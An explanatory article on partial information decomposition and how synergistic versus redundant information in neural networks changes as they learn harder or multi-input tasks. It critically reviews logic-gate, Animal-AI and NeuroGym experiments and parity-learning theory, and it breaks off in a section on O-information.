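# Synergistic information in neural networks as they learn harder and multimodal tasks

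## What synergy and redundancy mean and how they are measured in a network

Synergistic information, or synergy, is information that several variables carry together but none carries alone. Researchers use the concept to ask in exact terms whether an artificial neural network learning a harder task stores more of what it needs in single units or in combinations of units.

An artificial neural network consists of computing units, or neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each unit weights the numbers it receives from the layer before, adds them up and passes on a single number, its activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the task. Whatever the network has extracted from its input by a given layer must be present in that layer's activations. One unit may carry a fact by itself, or several units may each carry it, in which case losing one of them has little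 effect. The fact may also lie in a relation between units, such as whether two activations agree, in which case recording only one of the two reveals nothing about it.

*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, explains the difference between synergy and redundancy with two letters. If one letter is in cipher and the other explains how to decipher it, the information is synergistic, because the recipient learns nothing about the message from either letter alone and all of it from the two together. If both letters contain the message in plain text, the information is redundant. A method that inspects a network's units one at a time will find information that single units carry, whether in one copy or many, but will miss information that is available only from several units together.

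The usual way to separate these cases is partial information decomposition (PID), which splits the information that several *sources* carry about a *target* into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. Williams and Beer proposed it as a general extension of information theory in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010). In *The Partial Information Decomposition of Generative Neural Network Models* (2017), Tax, Mediano and Shanahan applied it to small networks as they learned to classify handwritten digits. Other groups have since applied it to deeper networks and language models.

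### Mutual information

PID starts from mutual information, the central quantity of the theory that Claude Shannon published in 1948. It states how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss; ten equally likely digits have an uncertainty, or entropy, of log₂ 10, about 3.32 bits. For a source X and a target Y the formula is

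I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ ( p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) )

where the sum runs over every pair of values that X and Y can take. The fraction compares how often two values occur together with how often they would do so if X and Y had nothing to do with each other. If the variables are independent, the fraction is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and so is the mutual information. The same quantity equals the entropy of Y minus the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once X is known.

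Mutual information captures any dependence, including ones that a correlation coefficient would miss. It also applies to groups of variables: I(X₁,X₂;Y) is the information that X₁ and X₂ together give about Y. However, it measures how much an ideal observer could infer, so a layer may carry information about the correct answer that no later layer uses.

### Three equations and four unknowns

Take two sources, X₁ and X₂. Redundancy R is the information about the target that each of them carries on its own. The unique information U₁ is what only X₁ carries, and U₂ what only X₂ carries. Synergy S is what becomes available only from the pair. PID ties these four quantities to three mutual informations:

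I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

An experimenter can calculate the left side of each equation from the probabilities, but the three equations have four unknowns, so there is no unique solution. For example, all three equations still hold if R and S each rise by a tenth of a bit and U₁ and U₂ each fall by the same amount.

Subtracting the first two equations from the third shows what the probabilities do settle:

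I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y) = S − R

This difference, called the net synergy, can be zero even when synergy and redundancy are both present. In *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, Griffith and Koch (2012) constructed a target made up of a letter and a digit. Each source alone reveals the letter, but the digit can be determined only by comparing the two sources. The system has one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy, so its net synergy is zero, the same as for two sources that carry no information about the target.

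Isolating synergy requires an extra rule that fixes one of the four quantities. Most researchers add a formula for redundancy, called the redundancy function, and then calculate the other three. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches in their review, with no consensus on which is best.

### Two redundancy functions

Much of the work on neural networks relies on minimum mutual information (MMI), which sets redundancy to the information carried by the least informative source:

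R = min{ I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y) }

The weaker source then has no unique information, because everything it carries counts as shared. Putting this R into the three equations gives

S = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − max{ I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y) }

MMI synergy is the information the weaker source adds about the target for an observer who already knows the stronger one. The main argument for the rule comes from Barrett (2014), in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing*. When the variables jointly follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and the target is a single number, every decomposition whose redundant and unique parts depend only on each source's separate relationship to the target reduces to MMI. *DIPHINE* (2026), a method that uses diffusion models to estimate decompositions, adopts MMI on the practical ground that no other choice has a closed-form solution for Gaussian variables. The rule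 has less support for non-Gaussian variables, where Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, warn that it may be inappropriate, though it still gives an upper bound on redundancy.

Barrett's Gaussian systems also show that simply adding sources together can produce synergy. Suppose the target is the sum of two independent sources and some noise, and its correlation with each source is 0.5. Each source alone carries about 0.21 bits about the target, and the pair carries 0.5 bits, which is more than the two separate amounts combined. MMI gives 0.21 bits of redundancy and 0.29 bits of synergy. Because the net synergy is positive, any other redundancy function that keeps all four parts at zero or above must also give some synergy. A positive value for synergy in a network is therefore weak evidence that its units interact in an elaborate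 way.

The older alternative is I_min, the function that Williams and Beer put forward with PID itself. It works outcome by outcome. For each value y of the target it uses the specific information, the average amount by which reading a source reduces the surprise of that outcome:

I(Y=y;X) = Σ p(x|y) log₂ ( p(y|x) / p(y) )

where the sum runs over the values of X. I_min takes the smaller of the two sources' specific informations for each outcome and averages these minima over all outcomes:

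I_min = Σ p(y) min{ I(Y=y;X₁), I(Y=y;X₂) }

An example from Williams and Beer shows how MMI and I_min differ. The target takes the values 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability. One source shows whether it is 2, and the other shows whether it is 1. Each source alone carries 0.918 bits about the target, and together they identify it completely, which takes 1.585 bits. Because the sources carry equal amounts, MMI counts all 0.918 bits as redundant, which leaves 0.667 bits of synergy. I_min takes into account that the sources are informative about different outcomes. It gives 0.585 bits of redundancy, a third of a bit of unique information for each source, and a third of a bit of synergy, half the MMI figure.

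MMI redundancy is always at least as large as I_min redundancy, because a minimum of averages is never smaller than the average of the minima. Since S − R is the same under both measures, MMI synergy is also at least as large as I_min synergy. Proca, Rosas and colleagues calculated their discrete results with both functions in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2024), whose experiments provide much of the evidence for rising synergy. They found the same patterns with both, with slightly higher synergy under MMI.

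### Four gates worked out in bits

Logic gates, which turn binary inputs into a binary output, illustrate these quantities. In the table below, the sources are the two inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the target is the output. The inputs are independent except in the second row, where they are always equal and the output repeats them. MMI and I_min give the same values in all four rows.

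| Gate | I(X₁;Y) | I(X₂;Y) | I(X₁,X₂;Y) | Redundancy | Unique to X₁ | Unique to X₂ | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of X₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Identical inputs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

XOR (exclusive-or) outputs 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. If only one input is known, the output is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the one bit of information about the output is available only from both inputs together.

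An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which happens in one case out of four. The output's entropy is 0.811 bits, and the two inputs together provide all of that information. If only X₁ is known, the output is certain half the time, when X₁ is 0, and has one full bit of uncertainty the other half, when it equals X₂. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so X₁ provides 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits, and by symmetry X₂ provides the same amount. Under MMI, these 0.311 bits are redundant and the remaining 0.5 bits are synergistic. *Multivariate information measures* (2011) gives the same split for the AND gate.

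The inputs to this gate are independent, however, and *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) took the view that independent sources share no information. If redundancy is therefore set to zero, each input has 0.311 bits of unique information and the synergy falls to 0.189 bits. The XOR values stay the same under either view, because neither XOR input alone has any information about the target to share.

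### More than two sources

With three sources, the decomposition also includes mixed terms, such as information available both from unit 3 alone and from units 1 and 2 together. Each term corresponds to a collection of groups of sources in which no group contains another. The number of terms grows rapidly, from 4 for two sources to 18 for three. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, give 7,579 for five sources and more than 7.8 million for six. Williams and Beer count more than 5 × 10²² for eight sources and a target.

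The number of equations grows much more slowly than the number of unknowns. Each group of sources has one mutual information, so n sources give 2ⁿ − 1 equations. With five sources, there are 31 equations for 7,579 unknowns. A redundancy function supplies the missing equations by assigning a value to every collection of groups. Each value includes whatever simpler collections already provide, so an analyst isolates one term by subtracting all the terms below it, a procedure called Möbius inversion.

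Jansma, Mediano and Rosas (2024), in *The Fast Möbius Transform*, showed how to do the subtraction without first building and solving the whole system of equations, which made larger decompositions feasible. Their method does not reduce the number of terms, and Riedl and Rosas still describe the full decomposition as intractable for six or more variables. Ehrlich and colleagues kept their digit classifier within this limit by using three successive layers of only five neurons. Studies of wider layers can compute only part of the decomposition.

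### Choices in applying PID to a network

The sources and the target are obvious in a logic gate, but in a network the experimenter chooses them, and the measured synergy and redundancy depend on that choice. In a network that has learned XOR, for example, the information that the two inputs carry about the correct answer is entirely synergistic, but by the last layer a single output unit carries the same bit on its own. A task that requires synergy between its inputs may therefore have none in the layers near the output.

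The sources are usually the activations of individual neurons in one layer, though they can also be input dimensions or groups of neurons. The target is commonly either the joint activity of the whole next layer, as in Proca and colleagues, or the correct label, as in Tax and colleagues and Ehrlich and colleagues. When the label is the target, only information relevant to the task counts, and the total information cannot exceed the label's entropy, which is 3.32 bits for ten equally frequent digits. Anything that influences the next layer counts when that layer is the target, even if it is irrelevant to the task. A network could therefore become more synergistic under one choice of target and less synergistic under the other.

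**How many units to read together.** *Pairwise synergy* is synergy computed for two units at a time and averaged over pairs; a layer of ten neurons has 45 of them. *Full-order synergy* treats the entire layer as one set of sources. Under MMI, for a layer of M units, it is

S = I(all M units; Y) − max I(M − 1 units; Y)

where the maximum runs over every way of leaving one unit out. It amounts to the smallest loss of information that the removal of any single unit can cause. I_min has a similar formula, and part of the appeal of both functions is that they yield an overall synergy for many sources without the millions of other terms.

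Pairwise synergy can be zero when full-order synergy is not, and vice versa. Suppose the target is the parity of three independent fair bits, which is whether the number of ones is odd or even. No pair of bits gives any information about it, so pairwise synergy is 0, while full-order synergy is 1 bit. Now take XOR and add a third source that duplicates the first input. Dropping either copy loses no information, so full-order synergy is 0. Two of the three pairs still fully determine the XOR output, so pairwise synergy averages two thirds of a bit. Proca and colleagues report that the two measures changed in similar ways across the conditions in their logic-gate experiments, and they use the pairwise one for their main results.

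Ehrlich and colleagues object to sampling neurons at all. Reading a few units at a time misses any information that requires more of them, which makes the representation look simpler than it is. Sampling can also make it look more complex than it is, because information that seems to need both neurons in a pair may be available from a single neuron outside the pair. An average over pairs is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on how much the whole layer depends on combinations of neurons.

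The formulas above need probabilities, but activations are continuous numbers. The simplest solution is binning, which divides each activation's range into intervals and estimates the probability of each combination of intervals from how often it occurs. Proca and colleagues used three bins between 0 and 5 for their logic-gate networks. Even with three bins, a layer of ten neurons has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible joint states, so finer bins quickly require more data than is available. They found qualitatively similar results with other binning schemes of up to ten bins. For tasks with continuous inputs, they switched to a Gaussian copula estimator, which transforms each variable to fit a bell curve and then applies the Gaussian formulas.

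Binning has a conceptual problem as well as a sample-size problem. An ordinary trained network is deterministic and almost always maps different inputs to different activations, so a layer's exact activations identify the input and therefore its label. Ehrlich and colleagues explain that the true mutual information between a layer and the label is then constant and equal to the label's entropy. Changes in a binned estimate during training reflect how the activations cluster relative to the bins. To solve this, they trained networks whose units can take only four or eight levels, which makes the discretization part of the network itself. Tax and colleagues did not have this problem because their units were binary and partly random.

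Synergy can be reported as an amount in bits or as a share of the total mutual information between the sources and the target. The share is called *normalised synergy*. Proca and colleagues normalise all the values in their main text. A share allows comparison between networks that carry different amounts of information, but it can rise without any increase in synergy. For example, if a pair of neurons carries 2 bits, of which 0.5 are synergistic, the share is 25 per cent. If training then removes 1 bit of redundancy, the share doubles to 50 per cent, although the synergy is still 0.5 bits.

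A less obvious difficulty is that the synergistic share of the information changes with the total. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, using two correlated Gaussian sources that contribute equally to a target. They increased the noise a hundredfold without changing the relation between the sources and the target. With their parameters and the MMI measure of redundancy, the synergistic share drops from about 56 per cent to about 26 per cent, so a system that looked mainly synergistic now looks mainly redundant.

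The same pattern appeared when they generated thousands of random Gaussian systems. Unique information dominated in most systems with a total of 1 nat (about 1.4 bits), while synergy dominated in most systems with 3 nats. They propose comparing each system with random ones that have the same total information, and reporting where its synergy ranks among theirs. This correction matters for harder tasks because a network that has to keep track of more inputs may well pass more information from layer to layer, and that alone could raise its synergistic share. Proca and colleagues divide synergy by the total information but don't make this comparison.

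## The case that synergy grows with the sources a task combines

Proca and colleagues hold that a network becomes more synergistic when its tasks require it to combine more sources of information. They released a preprint in 2022 and published the paper in *PLOS Computational Biology* in 2024. In their account, redundancy protects a network against noise and damage. Unique information is efficient when a network always performs the same task, or several tasks with the same structure. Synergy lets a network integrate inputs and use the same units for different purposes, which they see as important for general-purpose learning. In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas cited the finding as evidence that synergy increases with diverse tasks or modalities. Rosas co-wrote both papers.

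### Capacity and reuse

Proca and colleagues argue that a network's capacity for synergy grows exponentially with its size because synergy depends on groups of units. Ten units form 45 pairs, 120 triples and, in total, 1,013 groups of two or more, and each additional unit roughly doubles that total. For the same reason, they argue, a given number of units can hold more information synergistically than in any other way.

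Proponents cite *An operational information decomposition via synergistic disclosure* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020), which defines synergy as the information that a system can disclose without revealing anything about any single part. If someone tosses n independent fair coins in a row and reports only whether each coin matches its neighbour, the report contains n − 1 bits and gives no clue to how any particular coin landed. For ten coins that is nine bits out of ten, and the fraction approaches 1 as the number of coins grows. A large system of mostly independent parts could therefore keep nearly all of its information in the relations between them.

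The same calculation also shows that the capacity in bits does not grow exponentially. Ten binary units can hold at most ten bits under any code, and they already reach that limit when each unit carries a separate bit. The number of different facts that a later layer could read by choosing different groups of units does grow exponentially, but those facts overlap heavily because the ten activations determine all of them. Riedl and Rosas base their version of the argument on the number of synergistic terms in the decomposition, which grows even faster. But any of those terms can be zero, so counting them does not show how much information a trained network stores synergistically.

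Most of the 1,013 groups are also large, and large groups are fragile because a disturbance in one unit can corrupt the information the whole group carries. Proca and colleagues suggest that this may be why networks tend to have more synergy in small groups than in large ones. If so, networks leave much of the theoretical capacity unused.

The argument from reuse is stronger. Proca and colleagues contrast two ways for a network to handle two tasks. It can assign a separate group of units to each task, which makes the information unique, or redundant if several units carry the same information. Or it can use the same units for both tasks and distinguish the tasks by the units' joint activity, which makes the information synergistic. Suppose the answer to one task depends on whether units 1 and 2 agree, and the answer to another depends on whether units 2 and 3 agree. Unit 2 then contributes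 to both answers, although its activation alone reveals neither. The drawback is that a network that loses unit 2 can no longer do either task.

Proca and colleagues point out that a group of units serving only one task can be synergistic, so a rise in synergy does not by itself show that two tasks share units. They did not check which neurons served which task in their multi-task experiments.

Proca and colleagues offer two conjectures about why training might favour synergy. The first is that a small network may need a more efficient code to store more task-relevant information. The second is that the joint activity of several units can represent how similar two features or tasks are, which could help a network to generalise. If the first is right, a wider network learning the same tasks should have a smaller rise in synergy. The researchers tried wider layers, of twenty neurons, only in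 their logic-gate experiments, so this conjecture remains untested for networks that learn several tasks.

### Synergy in the human brain

The hypothesis came from neuroscience. In *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition*, Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2022) analysed functional MRI scans, which track blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity, from 100 people at rest. They divided the brain into 232 regions and examined them in pairs. The sources were the two regions' current activity, and the target was their joint activity a moment later. The researchers used an extension of PID, with MMI as the redundancy function, to isolate the information that a pair carries forward in time only jointly.

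They ranked the regions by synergy and again by redundancy, then subtracted one rank from the other. Regions that handle sensation and movement tended to rank higher for redundancy, while association areas, which receive input from many parts of the brain, tended to rank higher for synergy. A comparison with thousands of published imaging studies linked the more synergistic regions to social cognition, memory and cognitive control. Synergy also made up a larger share of the total information in humans than in ten macaques, while the share of redundancy was the same in both.

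Luppi and colleagues note that a region at the synergistic end of the ranking does not necessarily have more synergy than redundancy; its balance only leans further towards synergy than that of other regions. The comparison with published studies also placed multisensory processing at the redundant end, along with hearing and vision, which fits poorly with the idea that synergy reflects the combining of modalities.

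Synergy also appears outside association areas. *Distributed representations of prediction error signals across the cortical hierarchy are synergistic* (2024) describes recordings from five awake marmosets that heard sequences containing unexpected sounds. The signals carried synergistic information about the violated expectation even at the lower stages of auditory cortex. This study's target was a response to a particular kind of event, while Luppi and colleagues used the brain's next state, so the results do not contradict each other.

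Proca and colleagues discuss several studies of individual neurons, which are a closer parallel to artificial networks. In cultures of mouse cortical neurons, synergy was higher where more information flowed through recurrent connections, and Proca and colleagues attribute this to the integration of several features. In mouse auditory cortex, however, redundancy was higher when the animals responded correctly. Rebbin (2025), in a review of such measures in neuroscience, warns that researchers often claim more about the functions of synergy and redundancy than they can support with the arguments linking these statistics to cognitive mechanisms. Scans of people at rest cannot show that a need to integrate information produces synergy, because the researchers did not vary what the brain had to do.

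### Adding a barrier or lengthening the platform

Experimenters can vary the task an artificial network learns. Proca and colleagues built logic gates into Animal-AI, a simulated three-dimensional world for testing physical common sense in artificial agents. The agent stands on a platform with one pit in front of it and one behind. One pit contains a reward of 4 points and the other a "death zone" that deducts 1 point, and reaching either ends the episode. The agent cannot see into the pits, but the barriers around it indicate which one to choose.

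Each barrier is an input bit, with a wall for 0 and a cardboard box for 1. The reward's position is the gate's output. In the 2-bit XOR task, there are barriers to the left and right, and the reward is in one direction if they match and in the other if they differ. The 3-bit task adds a barrier in front, and the reward's direction depends on whether the number of boxes is odd or even.

The agents learned by reinforcement learning, so they weren't given correct answers and had to find by trial and error which movements led to reward. The network that chose the movements had two layers of ten neurons. Its main inputs were three *raycasts*, lines projected to the front, left and right that register the type and distance of the object they hit. It also received the agent's health, velocity and position. The agent had all the information it needed from the start of an episode, so the task required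 no memory.

All the agents began with 2-bit XOR. One group then moved on to 3-bit XOR, while the other continued with 2-bit XOR on platforms 10, 20 and finally 30 units long. At the end of each stage, Proca and colleagues froze the weights and calculated normalised pairwise synergy from pairs of raycasts to the first layer and for pairs of neurons in the rest of the network. They tested each agent on every barrier configuration in its curriculum, so the test inputs were the same at each stage.

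Synergy rose significantly between the end of the 2-bit stage and the end of the 3-bit stage (p < 0.01, n = 20), but it did not change significantly as the platform grew longer. Agents trained only on 3-bit XOR also had more synergy than agents trained only on 2-bit XOR, so the difference does not depend on learning the tasks in sequence.

A longer platform makes the task harder because the reward comes later, after the agent has passed through many more positions, but the correct direction still depends on the same two barriers in the same way. With a third barrier, the agent needs all three bits to do better than chance. Synergy rose only in the group that had this new source to integrate. If synergy simply increased with difficulty or with the number of tasks learned, it should have risen in both groups.

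The two curricula differed in difficulty, however, since the agents mastered all the distance tasks but never learned 3-bit XOR perfectly. Difficulty could still explain the result if synergy rises only when a task is hard for the network to learn. A two-input task that the agents also failed to master would be a better control.

Training time may also have differed. According to the 2024 paper, every stage ended when the agent reached the maximum reward or after 2 million steps. An agent that never mastered 3-bit XOR would have used all 2 million steps, while a successful agent on a long platform could have stopped early. According to the 2022 preprint by Proca and colleagues, the last task instead always ran for the maximum number of steps, which would have made the final stages of both curricula the same length.

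The sample was also small. The methods section lists ten models per setting, but the figure legends list n = 20. These numbers agree if n counts two measurements of each of ten agents. That would also fit the paper's other experiments, though Proca and colleagues do not explain it. If so, the paired test uses only ten differences and could easily miss a modest increase in the distance group. Proca and colleagues also tested the two curricula separately and did not report a direct test of whether synergy rose more in one than in the other.

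### Synergy without success

Synergy rose in the agents trained on 3-bit XOR, although they had not fully learned to combine the three inputs. Proca and colleagues conclude that learning the new task drives the increase, even when learning is incomplete.

The way synergy is measured could provide a simpler explanation. Pairwise synergy is zero for the parity of three independent bits, so it cannot directly detect the three-way combination the task requires, but it can detect that the network has started to respond to another input. Under MMI, a pair of raycasts has no synergy about the first layer if that layer ignores one of them. In the 2-bit task, only the left and right barriers matter, and they are one of the three pairs. As the first layer becomes more sensitive to the front barrier, the other two pairs can also contribute to the average.

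A network that responded to the third barrier without computing the parity could therefore show a similar increase in synergy. Proca and colleagues found the highest synergy between the input and the first layer, which is where such an effect would appear, though they call their comparison of layers preliminary. The result is good evidence that synergy increases when more inputs affect the network, but weaker evidence that the network has integrated those inputs as the task requires.

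### Two tasks in ten recurrent neurons

Proca and colleagues used NeuroGym, a collection of neuroscience tasks for training artificial networks, to study networks that have to retain two tasks at once. Their networks were recurrent, with a hidden layer of ten neurons. A recurrent network processes its input in time steps and feeds its hidden activations back into itself, which gives it a simple form of memory. In each trial, the network had to accumulate evidence over time and then choose the stronger of two stimuli. Each modality was a separate set of input dimensions; the experiment used no images, sounds or text.

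| Task | Modality 1 | Modality 2 | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DM1 | Two stimuli | No stimuli | Stronger stimulus in modality 1 |
| DM2 | No stimuli | Two stimuli | Stronger stimulus in modality 2 |
| CtxDM1 | Two stimuli | Two stimuli to ignore | Stronger stimulus in modality 1 |
| CtxDM2 | Two stimuli to ignore | Two stimuli | Stronger stimulus in modality 2 |

The four tasks form six pairs. Two pairs, DM1 with CtxDM1 and DM2 with CtxDM2, use the same modality for both tasks. In the other four, the two tasks use different modalities. Each network learned one pair. Sequential training ran for 40,000 steps on one task and then 40,000 on the other, while interleaved training ran for 80,000 steps on a mixture of the two. An extra binary input indicated the current task.

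After training, the researchers ran 100 test trials. The sources were the inputs and hidden neurons at one time step, and the target was the hidden layer at the next. They averaged normalised synergy over 45 randomly chosen pairs, using the Gaussian copula estimator and MMI.

For same-modality pairs, accuracy and synergy were similar whether training was interleaved or sequential. For different-modality pairs, the networks fell into two clusters, with higher accuracy and synergy under interleaved training than under sequential training. Among the networks with interleaved training, those that learned different-modality pairs had significantly more synergy than those that learned same-modality pairs (p < 0.0001; n = 60, which matches six pairs with ten networks each).

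Proca and colleagues attribute the two clusters to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network overwrites what it learned earlier when it trains on something new. A network that learns DM1 and then DM2 adjusts its weights to the second modality and partly loses the ability to use the first, so it relies on one modality at a time. Tasks in the same modality interfere less because the weights that solve one also help with the other. Interleaving prevents the loss by training the network on both tasks throughout.

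The sequential networks are a useful control because they had the same tasks and the same total number of training steps. Exposure to both modalities was not enough to raise synergy, which increased in networks that could still use both. However, the networks with less synergy also performed worse, so this comparison does not separate synergy from accuracy. Comparing same-modality and different-modality task pairs under interleaving avoids most of that problem, because those networks had learned both of their tasks.

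Synergy accompanied good performance on different-modality pairs, but in Animal-AI it rose without full success, so high synergy alone does not show that a network has solved its tasks.

### Switching between inputs and fusing them

None of the four NeuroGym tasks has an answer that depends on both modalities, although Proca and colleagues interpret their result as integration of information from different modalities. DM1 and DM2 present stimuli in only one modality, and the two contextual tasks require the network to ignore one. In a similar task, NeuroGym's *ContextDecisionMaking-v0*, a rule signal indicates the relevant modality, according to the documentation. A network that has learned a different-modality pair has to switch between inputs, but it doesn't have to combine them as a listener combines a speaker's voice with their lip movements.

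Switching between modalities can produce synergy without any fusion. In a simple example, A is the answer that modality 1 indicates, B is the answer that modality 2 indicates, and C is the rule that selects between them. Each is an independent fair bit. The output equals A when C is 0 and B when C is 1.

I(C;Y) = 0

I(A;Y) = 0.189

I(A,C;Y) = 0.5

The rule C alone gives no information about the output, so it has no redundancy with A. A alone gives 0.189 bits, because it matches the output three times out of four. A and C together give 0.5 bits, because they determine the output whenever C selects A. Their synergy is therefore 0.5 − 0.189 = 0.311 bits. Any redundancy function that stays between zero and the information in the weaker source gives this value.

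A and B are also synergistic, even though the answer on any single trial comes from only one of them. Together they give 0.5 bits of information, because the output is certain whenever they agree, and their net synergy is about 0.12 bits.

A network that learns a same-modality pair such as DM1 and CtxDM1 doesn't have to switch between inputs, because it can always answer from modality 1 and ignore the rule and modality 2. Part of the reported difference may therefore come from having to use the rule to select an input.

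Selection is unlikely to explain all of the difference in synergy. When DM1 is paired with DM2, only one modality has stimuli at a time, so a network could add up the evidence from both and ignore the rule. Yet Proca and colleagues report that synergy was consistently higher for individual different-modality pairs than for same-modality pairs. The four different-modality pairs all require stimuli from both modalities to affect the hidden layer.

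Together, the Animal-AI and NeuroGym results support the claim that the synergistic share grows with the number of inputs that influence a network's state, whether the task requires the network to compare them, add them or choose between them. This is narrower than a claim about modality integration. How much of the growth depends on the definition of synergy is a separate question.

NeuroGym also has a task that comes closer to fusion, *MultiSensoryIntegration v0*, which Proca and colleagues did not use. Stimuli in two modalities each favour one of the possible responses, and the correct response is the one with the highest summed strength. The task would not settle the question in its current form. NeuroGym's developers note in a source code comment that it is unfinished and that the two stimuli always point in the same direction, so a network could succeed by using only one modality.

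A better test would let the two modalities conflict. One group of networks would have to weigh the evidence from both, while another would receive the same inputs but follow a rule about which to use. More synergy in the first group would support the interpretation of Proca and colleagues. If the two groups had equal synergy, the number of active inputs would be the better explanation.

### Neurons with mixed selectivity

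Proca and colleagues also propose a link between synergy and *nonlinear mixed selectivity*, in which a neuron responds to combinations of stimuli and tasks. For example, it might respond to red only when colour is the relevant feature, whereas a neuron with pure selectivity would respond to red regardless of the task. Neurons with mixed selectivity are especially common in the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus, and earlier work connects them with flexible behaviour and complex cognition. Proca and colleagues predict, but did not test, that these neurons are synergistic and that neurons with pure selectivity carry mainly unique and redundant information.

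Artificial networks develop mixed selectivity on tasks of this kind. *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* (2025) reports it in recurrent networks trained to judge either the colour or the motion of a stimulus, depending on a cue. Individual units came to respond to several task variables, in varied combinations.

However, mixed selectivity does not necessarily mean that tasks share units. *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (Flesch, Juechems and colleagues, 2022) also examines networks that switch between two tasks. In the training regime that produced the most structured responses in the hidden units, up to about 60 per cent of the units responded during only one task, and the networks relied mostly on those units for their decisions. In recordings from monkeys, about 65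 per cent of the significantly responsive neurons were selective for colour in the colour task or for motion in the motion task.

Such units only partly fit the prediction. Their selectivity is mixed, because their response depends on both the stimulus and the task. But they form separate groups for separate tasks, and Proca and colleagues associate that arrangement with unique information.

The mismatch arises because mixed selectivity describes how one neuron combines its inputs, while synergy between neurons is information available to a later layer only from several neurons together. A unit that computes XOR has strongly mixed selectivity, but its output alone gives the answer. Proca and colleagues define a neuron's synergy as its average pairwise synergy with the other neurons in its layer, with the next layer as the target. By that measure, a neuron with highly mixed selectivity could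 have very little synergy.

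## Evidence from parity tasks, delayed generalisation and reservoir networks

The evidence for rising synergy so far comes from one group, Proca and colleagues, who both trained the networks and measured them with PID. Other researchers have looked for synergy in different networks, mostly with a measure that needs no redundancy function. None of the studies below repeats the Animal-AI or NeuroGym experiments, so they test the general idea, not the original measurements. This section starts with learning theory, which explains why networks acquire jointly held information late in training.

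### Learning a parity

Write each of three independent bits as +1 or −1, so that their parity is the product y = x₁x₂x₃. Averaging over the eight equally likely inputs, written E, gives

E[y · x₁] = E[x₂x₃] = 0

E[y · x₁x₂] = E[x₃] = 0

E[y · x₁x₂x₃] = 1

because any bit multiplied by itself is 1. A guess that uses only one or two of the right bits matches the answer exactly half the time, no better than a coin toss. A learner that has found two of the three bits therefore gets no sign that it is close.

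Most neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, the algorithm uses some examples to estimate the gradient, which is how a small change in each weight would affect the error. It then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the error. For a unit that only adds up its weighted inputs, with a loss that rewards agreement with the answer, the gradient for the first weight is −E[y · x₁], which is zero. The gradients for the other two weights are also zero.

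Nonlinear units do receive a faint signal. In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) consider an answer that is the product of k bits hidden among d inputs. At the start of training, the signal is of order d^(−(k−1)/2) for relevant inputs and d^(−(k+1)/2) for the rest. With three relevant bits among 100 inputs, and ignoring constants, the signal is about 0.01 for relevant inputs and 0.0001 for the rest. Distinguishing a signal of 0.01 from sampling noise takes roughly 1/0.01², or 10,000, examples. This agrees with their general estimate of about d^(k−1) steps to find k bits at once.

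In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues showed that ordinary networks can nevertheless learn parities. They tested fifteen network designs on parities of two, three or four bits hidden among 10, 20 or 30 input bits. With a suitable learning rate, every design solved every version perfectly within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs.

In most designs, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then dropped suddenly. During that time, the weights on the relevant inputs were growing steadily. Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million runs, which is evidence against random search, because random search would sometimes succeed early by luck. For an idealised network and parities of three or more bits, they proved that nearly all of the training time passes before the error falls below 49 per cent.

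The delay depends on whether the task offers intermediate steps. Abbe and colleagues compare two targets that both depend on four bits:

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

z₁z₂z₃z₄

In the first target, called a staircase, the single-bit term gives SGD an immediate signal about z₁. Once the network responds to z₁, the two-bit term makes z₂ easier to find, and so on. For the second target, the network has to find all four bits at once. Abbe and colleagues measure this difference by the *leap*, the largest number of new bits a network has to find at once when it learns the terms in the best order. The staircase has a leap of 1 and needs about d steps; the four-bit product has a leap of 4 and needs about d³. With 100 inputs, that is 100 steps against a million, ignoring constants. The general rule is a conjecture, which they proved for two-layer networks learning a class of functions of Gaussian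 inputs, under some restrictions on training.

The staircase also contains a four-way product, so synergy alone does not make a task slow to learn. Learning is slow when the network has to find several inputs with nothing simpler to build on. The agents that never fully mastered 3-bit XOR are loosely consistent with this, though they had far fewer inputs to search.

These results concern synergy between inputs about the correct answer. They predict that a network will learn late and suddenly when the answer depends on this synergy, but not that its hidden neurons will store the answer synergistically, since a single neuron can encode a parity once the network has computed it. Researchers have to measure the hidden neurons to find out how they store the answer.

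### O-information

Several groups have done so with O-information, which Rosas, Mediano and two colleagues introduced in 2019. It measures the balance between redundancy and synergy in a set of n variables:

Ω = (n − 2) H(all n) + Σ [ H(Xⱼ) − H(all except Xⱼ) ]

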